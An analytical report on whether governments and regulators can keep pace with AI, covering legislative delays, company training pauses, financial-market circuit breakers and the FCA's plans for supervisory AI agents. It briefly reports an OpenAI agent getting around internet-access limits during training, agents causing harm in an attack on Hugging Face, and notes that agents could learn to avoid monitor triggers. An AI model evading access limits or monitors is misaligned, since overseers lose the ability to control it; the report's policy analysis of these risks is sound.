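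Political choice is harder to identify, because officials rarely admit that they could have acted sooner. The EU's postponement is a fairly clear case. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later, so European institutions can change legislation quickly when they agree. Supporters of the postponement also had a practical reason, because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. AI agents could draft and compare such standards, but governments, companies and other interested groups would still have to agree on them.

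In Washington, 11 AI bills cleared committee during the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). AI could have summarised the bills in minutes, but party leaders would still have decided whether to hold a vote. Elections can change that decision. The November midterms gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for safety rules on the most advanced models, though divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) noted in December that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

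Export controls on AI chips provide another, disputed example. Lau and colleagues summarise a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Commerce Department officials spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, 25 days after the newspaper reported that American intelligence officials had linked a former Megaspeed executive to Chinese intelligence. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Officials had suspected the company well before they restricted it, so faster detection would not have removed most of the delay.

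### Fast action by ordinary means

The June directive is the best evidence that governments can act quickly. The Commerce Department sent it three days after Anthropic published the safety documents for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using export-control powers it already had. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

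Critics object to how the government made these decisions. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation". They consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote in Persuasion that it was not clear who had final authority to issue new rules for AI, or on what basis. No published rule in May specified which abilities would lead to a suspension in June, and a developer could not tell how to avoid another one.

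These are serious faults, but a legislature could correct many of them without slowing the response much. It could publish the grounds for a suspension in advance, require written reasons within a few days and let a court review the order while it remained in force. But Fukuyama thinks technical change would overtake detailed statutory rules almost immediately, so he asks how much discretion a specialised regulator should have. A law could let the regulator update a published list of abilities instead of naming them in the statute, though whoever wrote the list would then hold much of the power.

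Companies have also stopped work quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

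The pauses show that a developer can stop within days and that stopping is technically simple. They are weaker evidence that governments can rely on developers to stop, because each company chose what to pause, when to resume and how much to disclose. A company might also be more willing to pause after an embarrassing public incident than after a warning that only its own staff have seen.

### Falling behind, or time to adapt

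Some observers, including Satariano and Kang in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, conclude that governments are not keeping up with AI, and the years that legislation takes support them. If the length of task that AI can complete continued to double every 4.2 months, it would grow to about 14 times its starting value during the EU's 16-month postponement of its first high-risk duties, but by only about 5% in the nine days that OpenAI took to identify its agents. Legislatures are slow compared with AI progress, but a regulator that already has the power to act need not be.

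Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, reach a more optimistic conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. A new method may spread among researchers in weeks, but organisations must then change their routines, train their staff and learn where the product fails. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite software for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals.

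If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society adapts to AI about as fast as it adopts it, and institutions have years to learn from small failures before AI matters everywhere. They therefore prefer resilience, meaning better defences and quicker recovery, to drastic controls on AI development. METR's November results fit their view fairly well, since models still did badly on work that required judgement. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

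The Hugging Face attack is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents caused harm while their developer was still testing them, so slow adoption by customers could not have protected Hugging Face. But Hugging Face contained the attack within about two days by detecting an intruder and shutting it out, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Their argument is therefore much stronger for AI in hospitals and offices than for models that can do damage before anyone sells them.

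The records suggest that the first step of the argument holds for legislation, but not for every kind of official response. They count against the second step, because the longest delays came from political choices and from institutions lacking the necessary powers, which AI agents cannot fix. Ordinary remedies have to pass through slow legislatures, but so would a law giving AI agents official authority, so legislative delay does not support the second step.

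### Slowing AI instead

A government could also narrow the gap by slowing AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei published in September 2026, proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match it.

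If AI progress slowed so that the length of tasks AI can complete took twice as long to double, that length would grow a little under fourfold during the EU's 16-month postponement, instead of 14-fold. A slowdown would help every institution at once, including courts and small agencies that could never afford their own AI agents. It would also give the public time to object, which faster institutions often would not.

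Slowing down depends on cooperation that nobody has yet secured. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and a country that does so may fear the same. Outsiders would need to check that companies had really slowed, but evaluators such as METR still get access only when the companies allow it. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees', according to Mother Jones, yet it redacted the evidence that would have let others check METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. That estimate covers the period up to October, so it is too early to tell whether Amodei's essay changed anything there.

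Ramzanali and Lenhart see another reason for doubt in a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers and that later leaked. The bill would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics also thought its standard for blocking a dangerous model was so high that the government would never use that power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

Extra time helps only if governments use it. The EU had two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the date most high-risk duties were to apply, and still postponed them. A slowdown would give Congress longer to pass an incident-reporting law or create a regulator, but would also reduce the pressure to do either.

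## How financial regulators dealt with trading faster than people

Financial regulators had to deal with trading at machine speed well before AI agents arrived. By 2010, computers did much of the trading on American markets and could place and cancel orders faster than a person could read a price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, both had to respond. Their experience is the closest completed case of slow institutions governing an activity too fast for people to react to.

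### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of Europe's debt crisis. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Staff of the two agencies reconstructed what happened next in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

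The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand, so they soon started selling too, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. This trading made the fund company's program sell faster. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700, though no new buyer has appeared.

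Arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between markets, spread the fall to shares, as traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many firms had also built automatic pauses into their trading programs so staff could check whether the data were wrong. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses removed many buyers. For some orders, the only prices left were "stub quotes", placeholders that dealers had posted because a rule required them to always quote a price. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

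At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago exchange that runs the E-Mini market paused that market for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with the recovery. CME was praising its own system, but the timing supports its claim, because the fund company's program kept selling for another five minutes while prices rose. The S&P 500 was 8.6% below the previous day's close at its lowest point, 4.9% below at 3 p.m. and 3.3% below at the end of the day (SEC and CFTC, 2010). That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level.

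A rule for halting the whole stock market already existed, but the crash did not trigger it. The rule required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. A 10% fall would not have halted trading either, because the rule did not allow a halt at that level after 2.30 p.m.

The agencies published a preliminary report after 12 days and the full one on 1 October, nearly five months after the crash, according to the *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). Even then the explanation was incomplete. In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to related charges the following year. The five-second pause had worked even though nobody knew about him, because the software triggered it based on price alone.

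### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. According to the SEC, Knight had incorrectly installed new code in the router that sent its orders to the exchanges. This set off a defective old function that Knight no longer used but had never removed. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

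Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Investment Executive reported that Knight's systems had sent automatic emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The warning therefore came early enough, but Knight had no mechanism to stop the orders when nobody responded.

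The SEC had adopted the market access rule in 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. It makes brokers check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. As WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains, the checks must catch erroneous and duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or firm over a preset credit or capital limit. If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, a $300 million limit would have stopped the router after about two minutes.

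The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate checks, in the first case under the rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*. The fine came more than a year after the accident. Legally requiring firms to install pre-set stops does not protect anyone if the stops are bad, so a regulator also has to inspect them before they are needed.

### Market-wide halts and price bands

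American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day. They have changed the triggers several times since, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts. Since 2012 the rule has worked as follows:

- If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3.25 p.m., trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes.
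- If it falls 13% before 3.25 p.m., trading stops for another 15 minutes.
- If it falls 20% at any time, the market closes for the day.

The exchanges originally defined the earlier triggers in points on the Dow, so the rule became stricter as share prices rose, without anyone deciding that it should. The first trigger, 250 points, amounted to a 12% fall in 1988. The exchanges raised it to 350 points in early 1997, when that was about 5.4%. By that October, prices had risen so much that 350 points was only 4.5%, and a fairly ordinary bad day set off the first halt. The market reopened, fell another 200 points and closed early. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998, but chose 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high in 2010.

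AI thresholds can become outdated in the same way. A law that identifies risky models by a fixed amount of computing power will miss more of them as developers learn to build equally capable models with less.

Market-wide halts do nothing about a crash in one company's shares. In June 2010, about four months before the final report on the crash, the SEC approved a trial of automatic pauses for single shares. It approved a more refined system of price bands, called "limit up-limit down", on 31 May 2012, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The band depends on the average price over the preceding five minutes. Its width is 5%, 10%, 20% or more, depending on the share and its price, as SIFMA's *Flash Crash Anniversary* (2020) sets out. Suppose a large company's share has a 5% band:

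1. The share has traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes, so the band runs from $95 to $105.
2. A large sell order uses up all the buyers at $95 or more. The next buyer offers $93, and the exchange refuses the trade because it falls outside the band.
3. The lowest price at which anyone offers to sell is now $95. A 15-second countdown starts.
4. If buyers take the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, trading carries on. Otherwise trading in that share stops on every exchange for five minutes.
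5. Traders use the pause to enter and cancel orders, and the exchange that lists the share reopens it with an auction.

The band moves with the average, so it stops a sudden fall but not a steady one. A share that lost 1% every five minutes would be about 11% cheaper after an hour without touching the edge of its band. This is reasonable for shares, since a slow fall gives people time to think. The same design would be a weakness in a monitor for AI agents, because an agent whose behaviour drifted gradually might never trigger the monitor.

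### The audit trail

The 2010 investigation took so long partly because no single database held every order. In July 2012 the SEC decided to require one, the consolidated audit trail, which would record each order on every exchange from the moment a customer placed it until it was filled or cancelled. The SEC approved the detailed plan only in November 2016. The exchanges replaced the main contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

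Brokers generally send their data by the following morning, so the database helps investigators but doesn't stop anything as it happens. It also raised the kind of surveillance concern that cheap monitoring raises elsewhere, since it could show what any individual had bought and sold. In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. That July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for funding the database, ruling that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass the whole cost on to brokers.

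In February 2025 the SEC approved a plan by one exchange, NYSE Arca, to open for 22 hours a day, although the price bands covered only the regular session from 9.30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Regulators had to go through slow rule-making to extend the bands to the longer hours.

The audit trail is the least successful of the remedies, and the only one meant mainly to help officials understand what had happened. Better software could help them do that. The FCA, for example, is working on an AI agent for market monitoring that is meant for this slower kind of task rather than for halting trades.

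### How the automatic limits performed

On 24 August 2015, after bad news from China, American shares opened sharply lower. The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one, accounted for about 85% of the halts, by an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Some of these funds sold for much less than their holdings were worth.

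Normally traders would buy such a fund and sell the shares inside it until the prices matched. They cannot do this with much confidence if some of those shares are paused. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses followed both a surge in trading and a retreat by the firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell. Each pause followed the rules, but nobody had designed the rules for more than a thousand pauses in one day. Differences in when and how the exchanges responded also made matters worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016), and the exchanges began aligning their procedures.

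The market-wide halts were first triggered under the new thresholds in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March it did so within about a second of the opening, before most of its stocks had begun trading. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading promptly, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

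The Chicago futures exchange still halted trading by hand. It did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff waited to hear about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays, apparently without serious harm. But in the worst of the 2010 crash, the E-Mini fell 1.7% in 15 seconds, so a minute's delay then could have been expensive.

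The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market. Its members came from the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own system. They also could not observe what would have happened without the halts, and the index still closed 12% down on 16 March. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that more people bought the shares that had fallen furthest.

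### Whether an approaching halt makes people sell

Critics of trading halts worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders trigger a halt by rushing to sell before it traps them. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examined 3,271 interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading instead slowed as prices neared the threshold. The Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020 either. On 11 March, for instance, the S&P 500 fell by just over 6% but did not reach the 7% trigger.

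However, MIT Sloan describes research by Chen and colleagues in which price swings and trading volume grew as the market approached a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster near the threshold for a halt. It also reported that the New York Stock Exchange had observed the market then stabilising close to that threshold on three of the four days.

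China's experience suggests that threshold design explains some of the disagreement. Its exchanges introduced a market-wide halt in early January 2016, as Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) recalls. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market, and traders sold while they still could. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four days. Chen similarly warns that a halt "could backfire" if its threshold is too tight for the market's normal swings. Widely spaced thresholds that markets rarely reach seem much safer.

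### What carries over to AI

Financial regulators had software enforce trading limits quickly but left the slower decisions to people. Software at the exchanges halts trading within seconds, but people took many months to set the threshold at 7% rather than 10%. The market-wide rule adopted in 2012 was a trial for years, and the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to make it permanent only after the exchanges had studied the halts of March 2020. People also decided whether Knight had broken the law.

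This is good evidence that a regulator can govern something faster than people without full autonomy, but also that some actions have to happen at machine speed, because no official could have halted E-Mini trading in time. It refutes the second step of the argument only if a pre-set stop counts as an ordinary means. If it does, ordinary means controlled the worst effects of automated trading fairly well. If not, the evidence from finance suggests that institutions need one narrow agent-like capability, which exchanges and brokers can exercise on the regulator's behalf.

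The limits also left most automated trading alone. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that such trading had improved markets in normal conditions, but that some kinds might worsen a crisis.

AI is harder to govern in this way, mainly because danger can't be observed directly, as a share price can. A monitor for AI agents has to infer danger from behaviour, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it watches a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. If it catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will stop about 10,000 harmless sessions to catch nine dangerous ones. The operator would soon be tempted to turn it off. Agents may also learn what triggers the monitor and avoid it, whereas a trader who knows exactly where a price band lies still cannot trade outside it.

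Stock exchanges and brokers are also licensed, and few enough that a regulator can impose the same rule on all of them. A price band would be useless if traders could move to an exchange that ignored it. Large AI developers and cloud companies could carry out similar stops, but not for downloadable models that people run on their own computers. A brief stop also does little harm in finance, since markets already close every night, but a hospital that relied on an AI agent could not always do without it for 15 minutes.

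Exchanges can also undo some mistakes, but their power to do so is limited. They cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, which left the firm with most of its loss. Nobody can undo a theft of private data or the release of a model that thousands of people have already copied. For harms like these, the useful financial safeguard is the check before an order reaches the market. The equivalent for AI is a test before release, but testers would first have to agree on what to measure and what level is unacceptable.

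## Regulators that use AI agents

Stock exchanges use software to enforce limits that people set in advance. Some regulators now want software to do much more of their own work, including reading firms' reports, looking for signs of trouble and drafting responses. Their plans are early evidence on the third step of the argument, that agent-like capabilities can close the gap between AI and the institutions that govern it. Britain's FCA has one of the most detailed plans, based on a review by Sheldon Mills. Mills told the Financial Times that "it is an arms race" and that regulators had to adopt AI themselves to match the speed of change, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

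### Five roles for the person beside the AI

Mills measures an AI system's autonomy by what it leaves for a person to do. His autonomy spectrum, which draws on a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, has five roles:

| The person's role | What the AI does | Example in a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Summarises a firm's annual return |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Drafts and checks a report with a supervisor |
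| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | Links evidence from several firms and proposes questions |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions, and the person authorises key steps | Prepares an information request for a supervisor to approve |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits while the person monitors | Sends the request itself and records that it did so |

The levels are named for the person's role, which makes the names easy to misread. At the consultant level, the AI does most of the work and consults the person. Mills is also inconsistent about who decides at that level. In his summary, the AI recommends and the person decides, but in his chart he writes "AI leads, human gives guidance", which may mean that the person doesn't make the decision.

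Mills' sixth recommendation is that the FCA consider building an "agentic supervisory model". Agents would sort firms' submissions by urgency, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and look for patterns across firms. The FCA would develop AI to the consultant and approver levels but not to the observer level, and people would still decide whether to intervene or take enforcement action. This proposal is much more cautious than *The Agentic State*, in which agents could change the rules themselves. It would make the FCA faster and let it delegate some work. It might also make the FCA a little more unified, because Mills wants its supervision, policy, intelligence and enforcement teams to coordinate more closely.

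### One warning signal, from data to decision

Mills' best argument for the model concerns harm that no single firm can see. Suppose 40 insurers use the same AI system to assess claims, and an update makes it wrongly reject one extra claim in every 100. Each insurer handles 500 claims a month and normally rejects about 50, but chance often moves that number by six or seven, so five extra rejections would not stand out. Together, the insurers normally reject about 2,000 of 20,000 claims, and chance typically moves that total by only about 42, while the update adds 200. If claims are independent, chance would produce a jump that large roughly once in a million months.

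Under Mills' model, the case might go like this:

1. **The insurers send their claims data.** If they report every three months, the FCA waits about 45 days on average before it receives any sign of the problem. Daily reporting removes most of that wait, but the saving comes from the reporting rules and not from the agent.
2. **An agent flags the rise** and finds that all 40 insurers use the same model. This could save months, because no insurer's own figures would have made a supervisor look.
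3. **The agent drafts a request for information**, after comparing the rejections with what the FCA expects of insurers. This saves staff perhaps a few days.
4. **A supervisor reads the draft and approves it.** This step saves no time, and it may take longer than before if agents produce many more drafts.
5. **The insurers investigate and reply.** They save little time, particularly if they have to wait for answers from the company that built the model.
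6. **The agent checks the replies** against the claims data and lists the gaps, which saves a few more days.
7. **Supervisors decide** whether the insurers broke the rules and what to do about it. A good summary helps, but they still have to weigh the evidence and hear the insurers' explanations.
8. **The FCA acts**, by asking the insurers to stop using the model or by imposing a restriction. The agent saves almost nothing here.

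Spotting the pattern accounts for the largest saving, and most of that saving comes from pooling the insurers' data. With the pooled figures, an ordinary statistical program could find the rise if someone had told it to compare rejection rates. Unlike that program, an agent can look for patterns nobody has listed, but it will also find more coincidences. If it checks 10,000 patterns a month and flags anything that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times, it will raise about ten false alarms a month even when nothing is wrong.

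The FCA has already shortened the end of the process through an ordinary procedural change. Before 2021, it needed approval from its Regulatory Decisions Committee to impose a restriction on a firm, and the firm could argue its case to the committee in private. Now a firm that objects has to go to the Upper Tribunal, usually in public, according to Mondaq's *Beyond The Headlines*. The change also removed an early chance to correct the FCA's mistakes.

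The FCA can also act quickly with its existing powers. In June 2026, its joint head of enforcement, Therese Chambers, described a case in which the FCA suspected that a company's prospectus was part of a scheme to inflate a share price and then sell the shares. The FCA paused its approval of the prospectus, and the company abandoned its fundraising within two weeks.

### What is running and what is planned

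Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech called *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* on 19 October 2026. In it the FCA announced that it intends to become an "agentic regulator", according to the National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* summarises the aim as automating more supervisory work and intervening sooner.

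The table separates what British regulators use from what they intend to use.

| System | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and Markets Authority's Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool | Scan public tenders for signs of a cartel | In use |
| Competition and Markets Authority's consumer protection agents | Detect harm to consumers on a large scale | In development |
| FCA's document review | Help staff read firms' documents and decide faster | Planned |
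| FCA's "first responder" | Supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale trades | Under exploration in June, announced in October |
| FCA's anti-money-laundering tools | Help oversee about 60,000 legal and accounting firms | Under construction for a role that starts in 2028 |
| Mills' full supervisory model | Connect agents across the FCA's work | Recommended, for the FCA's board to decide |

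The first responder is the FCA's clearest example of an agent. It would work in wholesale markets, where banks, funds and large companies trade with one another, although Mills' review was about retail finance. In June Rathi said the FCA was "exploring" the idea as a way to tackle market abuse faster, using the billion rows of data the FCA handles each day. By October the agent had a defined group of firms to supervise and was meant to give human supervisors more time for complex work. The National Law Review gives no start date, trial results or error rate for it.

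Even a mediocre agent could improve supervision of those 9,000 firms if supervisors rarely look closely at them now. But if supervisors already examine the firms carefully, the FCA would be replacing human attention with an agent it hasn't yet shown to be as good. Whether the agent strengthens or weakens supervision also depends on what the FCA does with the staff time saved.

The anti-money-laundering tools have a different purpose. Currently, 22 professional bodies and the tax authority check that lawyers, accountants and company formation agents are not helping criminals move money. A bill would give that job to the FCA. It has passed the House of Lords, and MPs gave it a second reading on 10 November, according to RUSI's *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* (2026). The transfer should begin in late 2028 and finish around 2030, according to Mondaq's *FCA AML Supervision Reform*.

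According to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, the FCA already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, so the bill would add far more firms than the FCA regulates now. If a supervisor could review one firm a day, reviewing all 60,000 once would take about 270 supervisors a year. If software correctly picked out the riskiest tenth, reviewing only those firms would take 27.

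This is a good reason to use AI, but it has little to do with AI outpacing institutions. The FCA's extra work comes from a political decision to merge a fragmented system. RUSI supports the merger but warns that moving firms between supervisors will not, on its own, improve supervision.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigates cartels and enforces consumer law, is the only one of the two with a system clearly in use. Its bid-rigging tool looks for suspicious patterns in public sector tender data, such as three builders taking turns to submit the lowest bid for school repairs. The CMA also has an "Internet Lab" that simulates a consumer's path through a website and saves evidence for enforcement. Both tools are useful partly because the CMA does not have to rely on suspects' accounts of what happened. The CMA says such technology "complements, rather than replaces"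 its legal and economic analysis, so it currently seems to sit towards the operator end of Mills' spectrum.

### How many regulators use AI

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that about half of the 130 central banks and other financial regulators it surveyed had at least reached the pilot stage with AI. About 20% said they used AI widely or had transformed their work with it, compared with 40% of financial firms. Another 33% of regulators were running pilots, and 48% were only exploring AI or not using it at all. News reports in April 2026 suggested that only about one in five regulators had adopted AI, but that figure covers only what the report calls advanced adoption.

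Other surveys give very different numbers because they measure different things. In Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), about three quarters of 35 supervisory authorities reported some use of AI, up from 24% a year earlier. Their most common use was summarising documents. S&P Global's *Daily Update* (2026) reports that only 2% of financial supervisors widely use generative AI. These figures could all be correct, since a regulator whose staff summarise letters with a chatbot uses AI but has hardly become agent-like.

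The Cambridge Centre found that 31% of the regulators it surveyed were piloting or using AI to monitor markets and detect misconduct, 27% to supervise anti-money-laundering controls, and 25% to protect consumers. Many lack the infrastructure or skills for more ambitious uses. Nearly half use no cloud computing, and a similar share named a lack of AI training or of skilled staff as an obstacle. The survey also found that 63% had difficulty measuring the value of their AI, so adoption figures are weak evidence that it works.

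Regulators also lack simpler information. Only 24% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collect data on how financial firms use AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). They could fix this without an AI agent by sending firms a questionnaire, as the Bank of England and the FCA did (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made.

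### False alarms, and decisions that nobody approves

A-Team Insight's *Insights from the Mills Review for Wholesale Surveillance* gives an example of a false alarm in which a system that monitors traders' messages flagged the phrase "tweak the contract", but the traders were talking about a kitchen renovation. The example comes from Alex de Lucena of Shield, which sells surveillance software. Shield's agent can read the surrounding messages, close the case and record why.

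A regulator would have this problem on a much larger scale. If the FCA's software wrongly flagged one in a million of its billion daily rows, it would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at 15 minutes each would occupy more than 30 people full time. The FCA could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more real abuse. Or it could let an agent close the alarms that look harmless, as Shield's does.

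Letting the agent close alarms would undermine the limit Mills sets. Suppose it closes 980 of 1,000 alarms and sends 20 to a supervisor, who reviews each one carefully. The supervisor is an approver for those 20, but the agent has decided on its own that the FCA should do nothing about the other 980, and people are at most observers of those decisions. Mills wants the FCA to automate "routine, lower-risk processes", but a closed alarm is routine only if the agent judged it correctly. An agency could therefore reach the observer level without announcing it or even noticing.

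Shield keeps closed alerts in its system, where reviewers can reopen them or check a random sample. It also uses agents to search for problems that the first check missed. A regulator could copy both practices, but people would still need to do some checking, because agents that share a model may miss the same problems.

This problem also arises between regulators and firms. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of regulators and 63% of firms had built internal systems on outside companies' AI models, and OpenAI was the most common supplier to both. If a bank's compliance agent overlooks a suspicious payment, an FCA agent running on the same model may well overlook it too. Regulators therefore have a reason to choose models that the firms they supervise do not use, even if those models are slightly worse.

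### Data that firms supply about themselves

An FCA agent would learn about firms mostly from their own reports. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) stresses that the model depends on timely, structured and high-quality data from firms. Even a very capable agent can't find an unreported trade unless it has another source.

The FCA calls firms' transaction reports the "backbone" of its market oversight, but it will soon collect less data in them. From April 2028 it will cut the fields in each report from 65 to 52 and stop asking for reports on about seven million instruments that trade only in the EU. It will also require firms to correct errors from only the past three years, instead of five. The changes should save firms more than £100 million a year, and the FCA says the data it is dropping are duplicative or of little value. That is probably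 true for the searches its staff run today, but an agent that looks for unexpected patterns might have found a use for some of those data. More old errors will also stay in the records the agent searches.

Law firms and accountants may be even harder to supervise in this way. A share trade has a price, a time, a buyer and a seller, while a solicitor's check on a client's source of wealth might be a few pages of notes. An agent could read the notes quickly, but would find it much harder to tell whether the solicitor had asked the questions.

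Firms may also learn to tailor their reports to the agent. The National Law Review warns companies that automated analysis may prompt a regulator to contact them, and that this makes the data they submit more important. An honest firm will respond by sending better data, but a dishonest one could run drafts of its report through a similar AI model and change the wording until the model found nothing suspicious. Human supervisors can be fooled too, but a firm can't repeatedly test drafts on them before submitting a report.

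The best defence is information that the firm did not write, such as customers' complaints, findings from surprise inspections or the counterparty's report of the same trade. The FCA could also keep its agent's tests secret and change them often. Secrecy conflicts with a regulator's duty to tell firms what it expects of them, but the FCA could resolve much of this conflict by publishing the standards firms must meet and keeping secret how the agent selects cases for closer review.

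### Findings that a firm can challenge

A-Team Insight argues that firms should be able to trace and challenge a supervisory agent's conclusions, just as the FCA expects firms to account for their own systems. This is easiest if the agent only chooses where supervisors look. If it flags a broker and a supervisor then finds emails that show market abuse, the FCA can base its case on the emails, and nobody needs to know exactly why the agent flagged the broker.

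A regulator's decision is harder to justify if the finding itself depends on the agent. A tribunal would reasonably want to know why 300 trades together amount to manipulation when none looks improper alone. If the agent can't give a reason that people can check, supervisors have to rebuild the case by hand, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

Appeals may also catch fewer errors than lawmakers intended. According to Chambers, firms often agree voluntarily to the restrictions the FCA asks for. Mondaq notes that the FCA will impose the restriction if a firm refuses, and that firms also want to stay on good terms with their supervisors. An agent's mistaken finding could therefore restrict a firm's business without any court examining the finding. The FCA could reduce this risk by telling a firm when an agent contributed to a finding and showing it the evidence before asking it to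 agree.

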